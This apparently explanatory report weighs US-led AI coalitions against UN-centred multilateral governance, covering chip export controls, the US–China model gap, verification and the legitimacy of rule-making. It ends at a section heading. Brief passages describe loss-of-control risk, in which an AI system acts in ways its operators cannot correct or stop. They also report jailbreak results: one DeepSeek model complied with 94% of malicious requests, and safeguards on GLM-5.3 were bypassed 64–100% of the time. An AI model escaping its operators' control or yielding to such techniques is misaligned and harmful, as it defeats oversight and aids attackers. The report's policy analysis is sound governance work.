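# US-led coalitions and multilateral agreements in AI safety governance: conflict and complement

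## What are the US-led and the multilateral approaches?

International AI governance covers the rules, standards and institutions through which governments try to manage artificial intelligence together. Much of the current dispute concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, most of them in the United States and China. Two camps often agree about the dangers but disagree about which countries need to help write the rules, and when. One wants the United States and its allies to agree on rules first and bring other countries in later. The other wants all countries, or at least China, to take part from the start.

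### Risks that cross borders

The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, is a common point of reference on the dangers of AI. More than 100 experts worked on its second edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The report groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

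Some of these harms cross borders easily. A criminal with a capable model in one country can attack a hospital's computers in another. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers everyone the disease can reach. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes experts' substantial uncertainty about the size of this risk, since making such a weapon also takes practical skills and materials. Loss of control means an AI system acts in ways its operators can no longer correct or stop. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, leave people less time to step in, and an agent with internet access can do damage far from the company that runs it. Military escalation involves two sides, so if one army's autonomous weapons misread the other's movements, restraint on one side may not prevent a war.

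A government can inspect and fine companies on its own territory, but it has much less power over a foreign developer whose model anyone can use online, or whose model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) add in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that where rules differ, companies can choose the most lenient jurisdiction, and governments may loosen their own rules to keep those companies.

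### Coalitions, regimes and channels

In a US-led coalition, the United States organises a group of selected countries that share rules, technology or defence and can exclude others. A current example is Pax Silica, a grouping on AI supply chains that dates from December 2025.

A multilateral regime consists of rules and institutions open to all or nearly all countries, including rivals. The United Nations' global dialogue on AI governance is an early, weak example. China has since promoted its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which began in Shanghai in July 2026.

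A bilateral channel is a direct line of talks or an agreement between two governments, such as the one between the United States and China for AI incidents.

Scholars use "multilateral" in a wider and a narrower sense, which causes some confusion. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) starts from the political scientist John Ruggie's definition, in which three or more states coordinate their relations under general principles of conduct. A group of seven rich democracies could meet this definition. The paper also cites a narrower account by Vincent Pouliot, who distinguishes multilateral practice from small groups and "coalitions of the willing" because it is inclusive and does not discriminate between states. The argument over AI depends on the narrower sense, in which a coalition that China cannot join is not multilateral, however many allies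 it adds.

### The jobs of AI governance

Natorski reports that Maas and Villalobos mapped 47 proposals for international AI bodies in 2023, ranging in purpose from building scientific consensus to handling emergencies. Six jobs matter most in choosing between a coalition and a wider regime, and they need different members.

| Job | What it involves | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Common testing standards | Shared methods for measuring what a model can do and how its safeguards hold up | A few countries with skilled testers can begin |
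| Incident warnings | Telling other governments quickly when an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does | Two countries can begin; a rival's warnings are the hardest to replace |
| Limits on dangerous development | A ban on certain systems, or on building them without certain safeguards | Every country able to build them, rivals included |
| Verification | Ways for the parties to check that the others are keeping an agreement | Every country under the limit |
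| Control of chips | Deciding who may buy advanced chips and the machines that make them | The few countries that supply them |
| Sharing of benefits | Access to models, computing power and training for countries that lack them | Many countries, rich and poor |

Testing suits small groups. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies and argue that larger forums have less common ground. The members of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, also have many experts and legal authority over many of the leading developers. But larger groups can do technical work too. When Kerry and colleagues wrote, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, had members from 59 countries and had published 21 standards.

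Limits on development are different, because a country outside the agreement can build whatever the members have given up, leaving them with little safety in return for their restraint. Few countries could do this, however. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), US organisations account for 50 of the notable models of 2025, Chinese ones for 30 and South Korean ones for five, with one each from Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so the list probably overstates how many places are competing at the frontier. A limit that bound only the United States and its allies would miss the second-largest producer, while one that bound the United States and China would cover most of the field for now, even with almost every other country outside. An agreement can therefore include the main rivals without including everyone, a distinction that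 the word "multilateral" tends to obscure. Similarly, Kerry and colleagues see no route to a wider consensus on military uses unless Washington and Beijing agree first.

Verification matters most between rivals, who trust each other least. Part of the technology for it already exists. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's leading AI chips, has built software that could indicate which country a chip is operating in, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. Customers can choose to use it, and Nvidia has opposed a bill that would make location checks compulsory. Even a compulsory check would reveal only where a chip is, and verifying a limit on development would also require some way of knowing what the chip is computing.

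Sharing the benefits of AI requires the widest membership. A few governments can test a model for dangerous abilities, but they cannot alone supply the electricity, data centres, local-language data and skills that the African Union listed in its 2024 AI strategy. Kerry and colleagues give the United Nations an organising role and expect development banks, national aid programmes and companies to supply most of the money. They also observe that some countries with advanced AI worry that it could threaten human survival, while most countries with little AI worry more about being left without it.

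### Three meanings of US leadership

"American leadership on AI" can mean at least three different things, and an argument for one is not automatically an argument for the others.

A US-led coalition can be one that exists to make AI safer. Its members test models, warn one another about failures and hold back from work they judge too dangerous. They apply these rules to their own companies too. Such a coalition succeeds if accidents and misuse become rarer. The network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test models, came close to this idea when its members announced it in November 2024.

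A US-led approach can mean a coalition that exists to stay ahead of China. Such a coalition succeeds if it has better models, more computing power and more foreign customers than China. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan largely in these terms. The plan calls for exporting the American "stack" (the chips, cloud services and models that work together), countering Chinese influence in international bodies and tightening export controls. In 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios added details of an export programme, including financing for buyers and a scheme to join partner countries' leading AI companies to the American stack. Allies are customers as well as partners in this arrangement, and some are uneasy about it. The Atlantic Council brief reports a fear in Europe that Washington could one day switch off systems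 to extract a diplomatic concession.

It can also mean a worldwide agreement in which the United States takes the lead. American diplomats would draft the text, recruit other governments and offer the first commitments, and the United States would accept the same rules as everyone else. There is a modest precedent from 2024, when the United States and China each sponsored a resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly and supported the other's. Those resolutions are not binding, so they are weak evidence of what either country would accept in a treaty.

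These approaches differ in how they would treat China if it adopted strict safety rules and let foreign inspectors check compliance. A coalition formed for safety would have good reason to admit China, while one formed to stay ahead would not, since a China that builds AI carefully is still a competitor. A worldwide agreement would have sought such rules and inspections from the start.

Actual policies mix the aims. Chip restrictions can slow careful developers as much as reckless ones. When the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in November 2026, the statement in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* cited national security and the worldwide adoption of American technology, but did not mention accidents or loss of control. Supporters of an American lead often reply that it allows more time for safety work, which, if true, would link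 the two aims.

### Why chips give leverage

Governments have a chance of controlling where advanced AI chips go because the chips are physical goods that only a few firms can make. Ideas and software cross borders much more easily. An AI chip combines logic circuits, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of very fast memory that supply them with data. According to the research group Epoch AI, training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of these chips, and one current Nvidia chip costs roughly $40,000.

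No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. Makers of the most advanced chips depend on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most sophisticated kind. South Korean firms are major suppliers of the memory. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* identifies less famous bottlenecks. In about 2021, American firms held 96% of the market for chip-design software, and two Japanese firms held 96% of the market for the tools that coat silicon with light-sensitive material. If all these suppliers refuse to serve a country, it has to rebuild much of the supply chain itself. Access to advanced chips is therefore a club good, a benefit that members of a group can enjoy and deny to outsiders.

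Export controls are the legal means of denying certain goods to foreign buyers. They require a seller to obtain a government licence before sending listed goods abroad, and US rules also cover later transfers from one foreign country to another. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides on applications. It rejects nearly all of them under a "presumption of denial", but may approve a sale with conditions under "case-by-case review".

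The United States has both tightened and loosened its export controls on advanced chips. It imposed sweeping controls on sales to China in October 2022, and a year later it closed a gap that had let Nvidia sell chips designed to fall just below the limits. The Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world in January 2025, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the extension. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Reuters reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies.

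The November 2026 rule instead tightened controls. Earlier controls restricted where a chip could go but mostly ignored who used it, so a company in Shenzhen could legally rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. Sellers now need a licence to supply any foreign data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered firms, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. The rule also added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the list of countries where sending such chips requires a licence, bringing the total to about 45.

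The controls appear to be limiting China's AI computing power, although smugglers get around them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It attributes the gap mainly to a shortage of fast memory and to weaker chips, since China cannot buy the best lithography machines. About 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

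American leverage also depends on allies whose companies lose sales. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that US toolmakers are not allowed to service their machines in Chinese plants that make advanced chips, but Dutch and Japanese firms still are. Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to press both countries to adopt American restrictions within 150 days. China accounted for 19% of ASML's system sales in the first quarter of 2026. The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales* reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, travelled to Washington in June to object. Sjoerdsma agreed that sensitive technology should stay out of the wrong hands, but insisted that the Netherlands must decide for itself how to ensure that.

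## What is the case for starting with a US-led coalition?

Supporters of a coalition want to use the leverage over chips to bargain with other governments. The United States and its partners would give advanced AI technology to governments that accept their rules and withhold it from the rest. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, gave one of the fullest versions of this argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026).

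### How Amodei's coalition would work

Amodei wants democracies to develop powerful AI first, for two reasons. The first is military advantage. He predicts that if more computing power keeps making AI better for another year or two, the result may be "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A government with 100 million such geniuses could assign 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to making drones, and others to weapons research and intelligence. Amodei compares a country that lacks this technology, or trails by three years, to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make dictatorships permanent, partly because automated weapons would carry out orders that human soldiers might refuse.

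Members of the coalition Amodei proposes would share chips and chipmaking machines freely with each other and work together to deny them to adversaries. He supports the MATCH Act and wants allied democracies to consider similar laws.

Members would also coordinate their safety rules. Under the rules Amodei proposes for the United States, independent testers would examine every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. If members adopted compatible standards, companies would duplicate less work and regulators could learn from each other how to measure the risks.

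The other benefits of membership are economic and military. Members that aligned their approval rules for medicines, for example, could more quickly test and approve drugs developed with AI. Members would also defend one another, pooling intelligence and making sure the group produced enough AI-powered drones and cyberdefences.

Amodei expects democracies to join first. The coalition would then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards, and it would keep increasing the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of staying out. (Whether such incentives make a coalition grow is a separate question.) Ideally the whole world would join. If it does not, Amodei argues, democracies will still be in the best position to contain and outcompete governments that remain committed to repression.

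This fallback should appeal to officials who doubt that China would join, since the coalition benefits its members either way. But the fallback probably makes the invitation less convincing in Beijing. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression, so even if China kept every safety rule, it would have to give up much of its surveillance system to qualify. Amodei's coalition is therefore partly a safety agreement and partly an alliance against authoritarian government.

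### Earlier versions and their offers

The idea took shape in 2024, when Cullen O'Keefe, who had previously worked at OpenAI, proposed in *Chips for Peace* that states make three commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home, to share its benefits, and to stop outsiders from undercutting the first two. The paper takes its name and some of its logic from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech about promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers.

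Two weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for a US-led coalition in the *Washington Post*. He wrote that the choice was between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian states, and that "there is no third option" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). He asked for stronger security at AI companies, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and investment, and new institutions to set global norms. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* adds that he wanted poorer countries to have a part in those institutions, and notes that several of his requests would raise OpenAI's profits. Amodei has a similar financial interest, since export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

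Amodei first made his version of the case later that year in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that democracies gain a clear advantage in AI and use it as both "stick" and "carrot". The MIT physicist Max Tegmark quotes this passage in a critical reply, *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Altman returned to the subject in July 2026 with a plan for an international forum, described in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

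| Proposal | What a country must do | What it receives | What outsiders face |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe, July 2024 | Regulate frontier AI, share benefits, help deny dangerous systems to outsiders | A choice that could include cheaper access to models, help adapting them, reserved computing power, training and cash | No access to frontier chips and software |
| Altman, July 2024 | Side with the democratic coalition | Wider access to AI, including open-source models | Export controls |
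| Amodei, late 2024 | Support the coalition's strategy to promote democracy | A share in the benefits of powerful AI | Isolation and a militarily superior rival |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Meet the coalition's standards, reject AI-powered repression | Chips, chipmaking machines, economic cooperation, mutual defence | No access to chips or the machines that make them |
| Altman, July 2026 | Take part in the forum and follow its rules | Access to the technology | No promise of access |

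O'Keefe gives the most detail on compliance. A central organisation would write standards, and each member would put them into its own law. Its experts would carry out inspections, members would assess each other, and powerful members would use their intelligence services and diplomats to catch anything these checks missed. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software.

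The threat of expulsion works only if the coalition can take the benefits back. A country that already holds the chips and a copy of the model could leave and keep both, so O'Keefe wants generous benefits that end when a member leaves. Access to a model over the internet is easier to withdraw than a shipment of chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly recommended that the United States help partners use valuable AI applications so that they feel less need for frontier computing power of their own. But a benefit the coalition can withdraw leaves the recipient dependent on it, and some Europeans already fear such dependence on American AI. O'Keefe's partial answer is to let likely recipients help design the package from the beginning, which would also address some of the doubts about the coalition's legitimacy.

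### A lead as time for safety

People who argue that a coalition would make AI safer than a wider agreement would usually say that a country with a comfortable lead can be careful without falling behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes this argument by describing two possible futures.

In the first scenario, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and made distillation much harder. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one, and Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, which gives democracies "breathing room" to write the rules.

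In the second future, the United States has left the gaps open or loosened its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and they spread through China's economy and army faster than American models spread at home. Huawei and Alibaba also win customers in poorer countries by offering cheap data centres that run on older chips.

Anthropic expects a close race to damage safety in both the US and China. A company that delays a release for testing may lose customers to a foreign rival, and a government that requires the tests may worry about giving away its lead. Anthropic also thinks the US could influence Chinese safety practice more easily if it were well ahead.

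The evidence on Chinese safety practices is fairly strong. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When US government testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But these figures are better evidence of the danger of a Chinese lead than of the effect of a close race. American companies were in the same race and had better safeguards, so something other than the distance between competitors must explain much of the difference.

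### How large the lead is

The present lead is much shorter than the one Anthropic hopes for. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best models with downloadable weights and identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3. The 29-day increase is just the time that passed between those dates, since the count rises until the next strong Chinese release and then drops.

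The gap is wider in hacking. China's GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute had put the gap in cyber abilities at four to seven months for slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a gap of about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

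All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is only a proxy for comparing China with the United States. The true gap could be smaller, because some Chinese companies now keep their best models closed, or larger, because American companies may have stronger unreleased models. Still, three to seven months is a reasonable summary, and Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months is roughly four to eight times Raschka's figure.

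A short lead leaves little time to slow down for safety. If every American company paused development for three months to work on safety while Chinese companies kept their present pace, the lead would be gone by Raschka's measure, and the two countries would be in the neck-and-neck race that Anthropic considers most dangerous. If Washington wanted to keep a two-month lead, the pause could last only about one month. It would also have to bind all American companies at once. OpenAI, Google and Meta all have models that rank between Anthropic's best and China's best, so a company that paused alone would lose its place to an American competitor first. The United States can therefore use its lead to slow down only if it has national rules, such as the mandatory tests that Amodei proposes.

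The release of Claude Mythos Preview is one good example of what defenders can do with a head start of a few months. Anthropic announced the model, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic says the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. About five months after the announcement, GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to anyone who downloaded it. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

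Those months were useful, but Anthropic kept building while it held back the release, and by June it had newer models on the market. Defenders can repair known kinds of software flaw in five months, but nobody knows how long it would take to learn to control a far more capable AI. Delaying release also does not help if the danger begins while a company is still training or testing the model.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested in November 2026 that the gap might grow to nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to rented Nvidia chips and American companies were getting better at preventing distillation. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had reportedly delayed releases because it lacked chips. Mozilla's figures suggest that the gap is shrinking, since the task length that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every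 5.5 months for closed models. But Mozilla's data stop in September, before the new chip rule, so they can't show whether the gap will grow under it.

How much a pause would shrink the American lead also depends on why China is close. If Chinese companies keep up mainly by distilling American models, as Anthropic maintains, an American pause would slow them too, because they would have nothing new to copy. The lead would then last longer than the simple subtraction suggests. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, thinks distillation explains at most a small part of Kimi K3's strength and credits its makers' skill in data, design and training. If Lambert is right, Chinese companies would keep improving during an American pause.

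### Racing to build what nobody can control

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark objects that the West would not benefit from winning a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. Amodei's 2024 plan included "scaling quickly", which Tegmark reads as racing to build AGI. If the West does this, he argues, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. He also expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. An ordinary arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a "suicide race" because both sides lose once either builds AGI.

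Amodei accepts that people could lose control of AI. He disagrees with Tegmark about the odds, and his 2026 essay gives more space to prevention than the passage Tegmark attacked. Loss of control is among the four dangers that would justify blocking a model, and Amodei allows that stricter measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble weaponisable nuclear material. He does not say when the coalition itself should stop. If Tegmark is right about control, when to stop is the decision that matters, and the coalition's lead helps only if it is willing to use up that lead by pausing. Tegmark is prepared to wait a couple of decades for safe AGI, and even a 24-month lead would cover only a small part of that wait.

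He proposes instead that each country promote "tool AI", systems that people can control, and ban AGI until its makers can give numerical guarantees of safety, as makers of jet engines do. He expects the United States and China to adopt such rules separately, out of self-interest, and then press other countries to follow. This plan does not require trust at the start, but it works only if both governments come to believe that AGI would endanger whoever builds it. If Beijing thought it could control AGI, American restraint would leave China free to build it first.

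A reader's comment below Tegmark's essay suggests that the disagreement also comes from which danger people fear more. Those who fear permanent dictatorship more than loss of control will accept some risk of an accident to keep China from winning, while the others will not. Better measurements of the lead would not change either group's mind.

### Does denial provoke a race?

Another objection is that withholding chips gives China a reason to build its own and to treat AI as a contest for survival. O'Keefe wrote that his own plan, Chips for Peace, would be "seriously weakened" if China built an independent chip industry and was not a member, but he left open whether China should be one.

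Anthropic replies that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. China launched its main industrial programme, Made in China 2025, and its national chip fund years before the American controls. The results so far are modest. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's output of computing power will fall to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, against 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. But the same article reports that DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, the kind of adaptation that critics of the controls predicted.

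This reply is persuasive on whether China can catch up in the next year or two, but weaker on how China will behave in the meantime. Denial can slow a rival while making it more determined. A government that is behind may also refuse to discuss limits on AI, since a limit agreed today would keep it in second place. Anthropic instead expects China to cooperate more readily when it is far behind, but offers no example of this happening.

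### From better models to dominance

Amodei's comparison of Marines and swordsmen assumes a gap of three years. The measured gap is about three to seven months, so the comparison does not describe the present. Having the best model also does not guarantee that a country will get the most use out of AI. Anthropic concedes this, and in its second scenario China gains the advantage with slightly worse models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply.

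There are signs of this already. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes software developers' requests to hundreds of models, seven of the ten most used models in August 2026 were Chinese open-weight ones, by Mozilla's count. They are popular partly because they are cheap. Closed models accounted for 96% of spending on models there between May and September 2025, so Chinese companies may be gaining users without earning much from them. But for a coalition that wants to set the world's rules, the number of users may matter more than the revenue, because a country already well served by Chinese models has less to gain from joining.

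Supporters can answer that a small lead may not stay small. The country with more computing power can run more experiments, and once AI does much of the research, better models will help build their successors. A three-month lead could then represent as much progress as a year does today. A modest lead might therefore become decisive, but the leader would also forgo far more progress for each month it spent on safety.

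## What is the case for including rivals and the rest of the world from the start?

Even a large American lead would not prevent an AI accident in another country. Jordan Ryan raised this problem in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Toda Peace Institute, June 2026), a reply to Amodei's essay of the same month. Ryan (2026) supports Amodei's call for independent testing of frontier models and for government power to block dangerous ones, but objects to a closed group of states writing the rules for everyone.

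Ryan argues that dangerous AI can do harm across any border, that inspectors need access to rivals as well as friends, and that governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Each argument supports including a different set of members.

### Dangers that ignore membership

An engineered disease or an AI system out of human control would threaten people regardless of their governments' alliances. Ryan adds that many developing countries would suffer badly, because their hospitals have little spare capacity, their cyberdefences are weak and their economies depend on a few digital platforms.

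Every country therefore has an interest in AI safety, but an agreement does not necessarily need every country to sign it. Preventing harm depends on the countries where it could start, and very few can train a frontier model. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15% (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). A coalition that withholds chips can stop most other countries from building frontier models, whether or not they agree to its rules. Withholding chips has not stopped China, so the need for coverage is a much stronger reason to include China than to include every country.

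A hacker could misuse an open-weight model from almost any country, and the local police would have to catch them. So an agreement about the use of models would need nearly all countries, while one about training or releasing them could work with a few members.

Franklin (2026), in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that whoever builds very advanced AI first could use it to protect against other people's mistakes, as supporters of a coalition might argue. If the United States won the race, Franklin argues, China would probably speed up its own work to try to catch up, and a safe American system would not fully protect anyone from a dangerous Chinese one.

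### Inspecting a rival

A coalition can inspect its own members fairly easily, but it learns the least about the country its members are most worried about. Ryan argues that inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, and some of the largest risks are in China.

However, a country that joins an agreement may still refuse to let inspectors in. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) judge in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. They also think the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home.

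Ryan acknowledges that verification is hard, citing the 2001 failure of talks on biological weapons inspections, and concludes that governments should start work on it early. This is good advice if the obstacle is technical, but an early start would help with secrecy only if it produced checks that reveal fewer secrets. Beijing might accept an inspector who could confirm how much computing power a company had used to train a model without seeing the model, and American companies might prefer that too. A worldwide limit is close to impossible to verify without China's participation, though verification could still fail if China takes part.

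### Who writes the rules

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, count 118 countries that have no part in existing international AI initiatives. They concede that the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, can agree on technical standards faster than the UN, but they see the UN as more legitimate because every country belongs to it.

Many of those countries now want a say. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (The Straits Times, 2026). Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not merely receive standards they had little part in shaping. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the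 UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects similar statements. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", and South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for an African stake in the rules.

Tony Oweke used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* (2026), he explains that many of these governments believe richer countries designed the international tax and debt systems unfairly, and are now trying to correct both through the UN. He says they want to take part in making AI rules early so that they do not have to repeat this effort.

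The tax and debt disputes are good evidence that governments resent rules written without them and try to replace those rules, but weaker evidence that governments obey rules they helped write. Countries sometimes break treaties they negotiated, and often follow foreign rules when their access to a market or chips depends on it. Legitimacy probably matters most for cooperation that other countries cannot easily buy or force, such as promptly reporting an embarrassing AI accident.

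Ryan also thinks exclusion is especially damaging for democracies, because a coalition that claims authority from democratic principles weakens that claim when it shuts others out. A defender of the coalition could answer that many governments at the UN do not represent their own people, so giving every government a seat does not give everyone a voice. But that argument does not justify excluding Barbados or South Africa, which are democracies.

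### Ryan's four steps

Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to open talks on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in its capabilities. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting testing and reporting standards. Specialists would draw on arms control experience to design checks that work between governments that distrust each other. Finally, an international body would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary, with the UN, regional organisations and independent assessors working together.

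Designing checks is the easiest of these to begin, since researchers can do it before any government agrees to an inspection. Giving exposed countries a central role would take more preparation. Camelli and de Mooij cite a finding that more than 150 countries have no computing hubs for AI, and few of them could test a frontier model today. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, therefore treat training and testing tools for regulators as the foundation of AI governance. They admit that officials in Asia, busy keeping up with foreign AI products, have made little progress on catastrophic risk.

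Ryan's last step is by far the most ambitious, because it would give the power to block a dangerous model to an international body instead of a national government. Washington and Beijing would both have to let outsiders block their own companies' products. If Wilkinson and colleagues are right about the two governments, neither would agree to this now.

### A UN-centred plan from China

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a plan by a mostly Chinese group of researchers, proposes something similar. It came from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind the plan, and staff from Alibaba, Tencent and other companies took part.

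Their version of the coverage argument is the "barrel effect". Just as a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest plank allows, a gap in one country's regulation can put every country at risk. They criticise governments that write exclusive rules in "small cliques" and use export controls to gain an advantage. They believe these practices make countries less willing to share information in a crisis.

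The proposed platform would have a mandate from the General Assembly, set standards and oversee how countries apply them. Treaties would gradually make the obligations binding. In an emergency, governments could act together to suspend hazardous research, halt the release of a system or restrict its funding. Countries with leading developers would carry more responsibility for assessing frontier models, and the countries those models affect would have a right to supervise. If applied evenly, these rules would constrain Chinese companies as well as American ones.

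The plan is less clear about what would happen if a government refused to comply. It calls for regular public assessments that would damage the reputation of countries that break the rules, but it also insists on sovereign equality and respect for each country's "AI governance rights". Beijing could endorse all of this and still turn inspectors away. The group's claim that export controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI is only partly right. Chinese models have stayed close to American ones, but Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the controls have limited China's supply of computing power. The plan is better evidence of what Chinese experts will support in public than of what their government would sign.

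### Slow talks and weak texts

Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in July 2026 that agreement among the UN's 193 members is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met that month, is not supposed to negotiate. Its discussions will contribute to a wider review of the UN's digital policy, which Oweke expects between October 2027 and August 2028. That review could lead to talks on a treaty or end the UN's work on AI.

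Treaty talks on that timetable would start one to two years from now at the earliest. Open-weight models have recently matched the best closed ones within three to seven months, so anyone will probably be able to download a model with today's most worrying abilities before the talks begin. The General Assembly could open talks sooner, as Ryan wants, but it would still need the countries that build the models to take part.

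Texts that everyone can accept also tend to be vague. The co-chairs of the July meeting listed four areas of emerging agreement, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The first was that AI holds promise for development and has wide-ranging implications, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity. Few governments would dispute this, and it doesn't require any of them to change a law. Large meetings can also be unwieldy. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) called the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 too crowded to produce a meaningful agreement.

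Enforcement is harder still. The UN generally cannot override its members on technology, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out, while a coalition can at least withhold chips.

They suggest that governments write short, ready-made treaties now, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks, and adopt them when a crisis weakens resistance. This has some precedent, since the Chernobyl disaster helped produce agreement on nuclear safety. But governments' response to COVID-19 was disjointed, which Wilkinson and colleagues treat as a warning. The approach also needs a crisis frightening enough to change minds but mild enough to leave time for a treaty. An engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI might not be mild enough.

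### Rules on speech and surveillance

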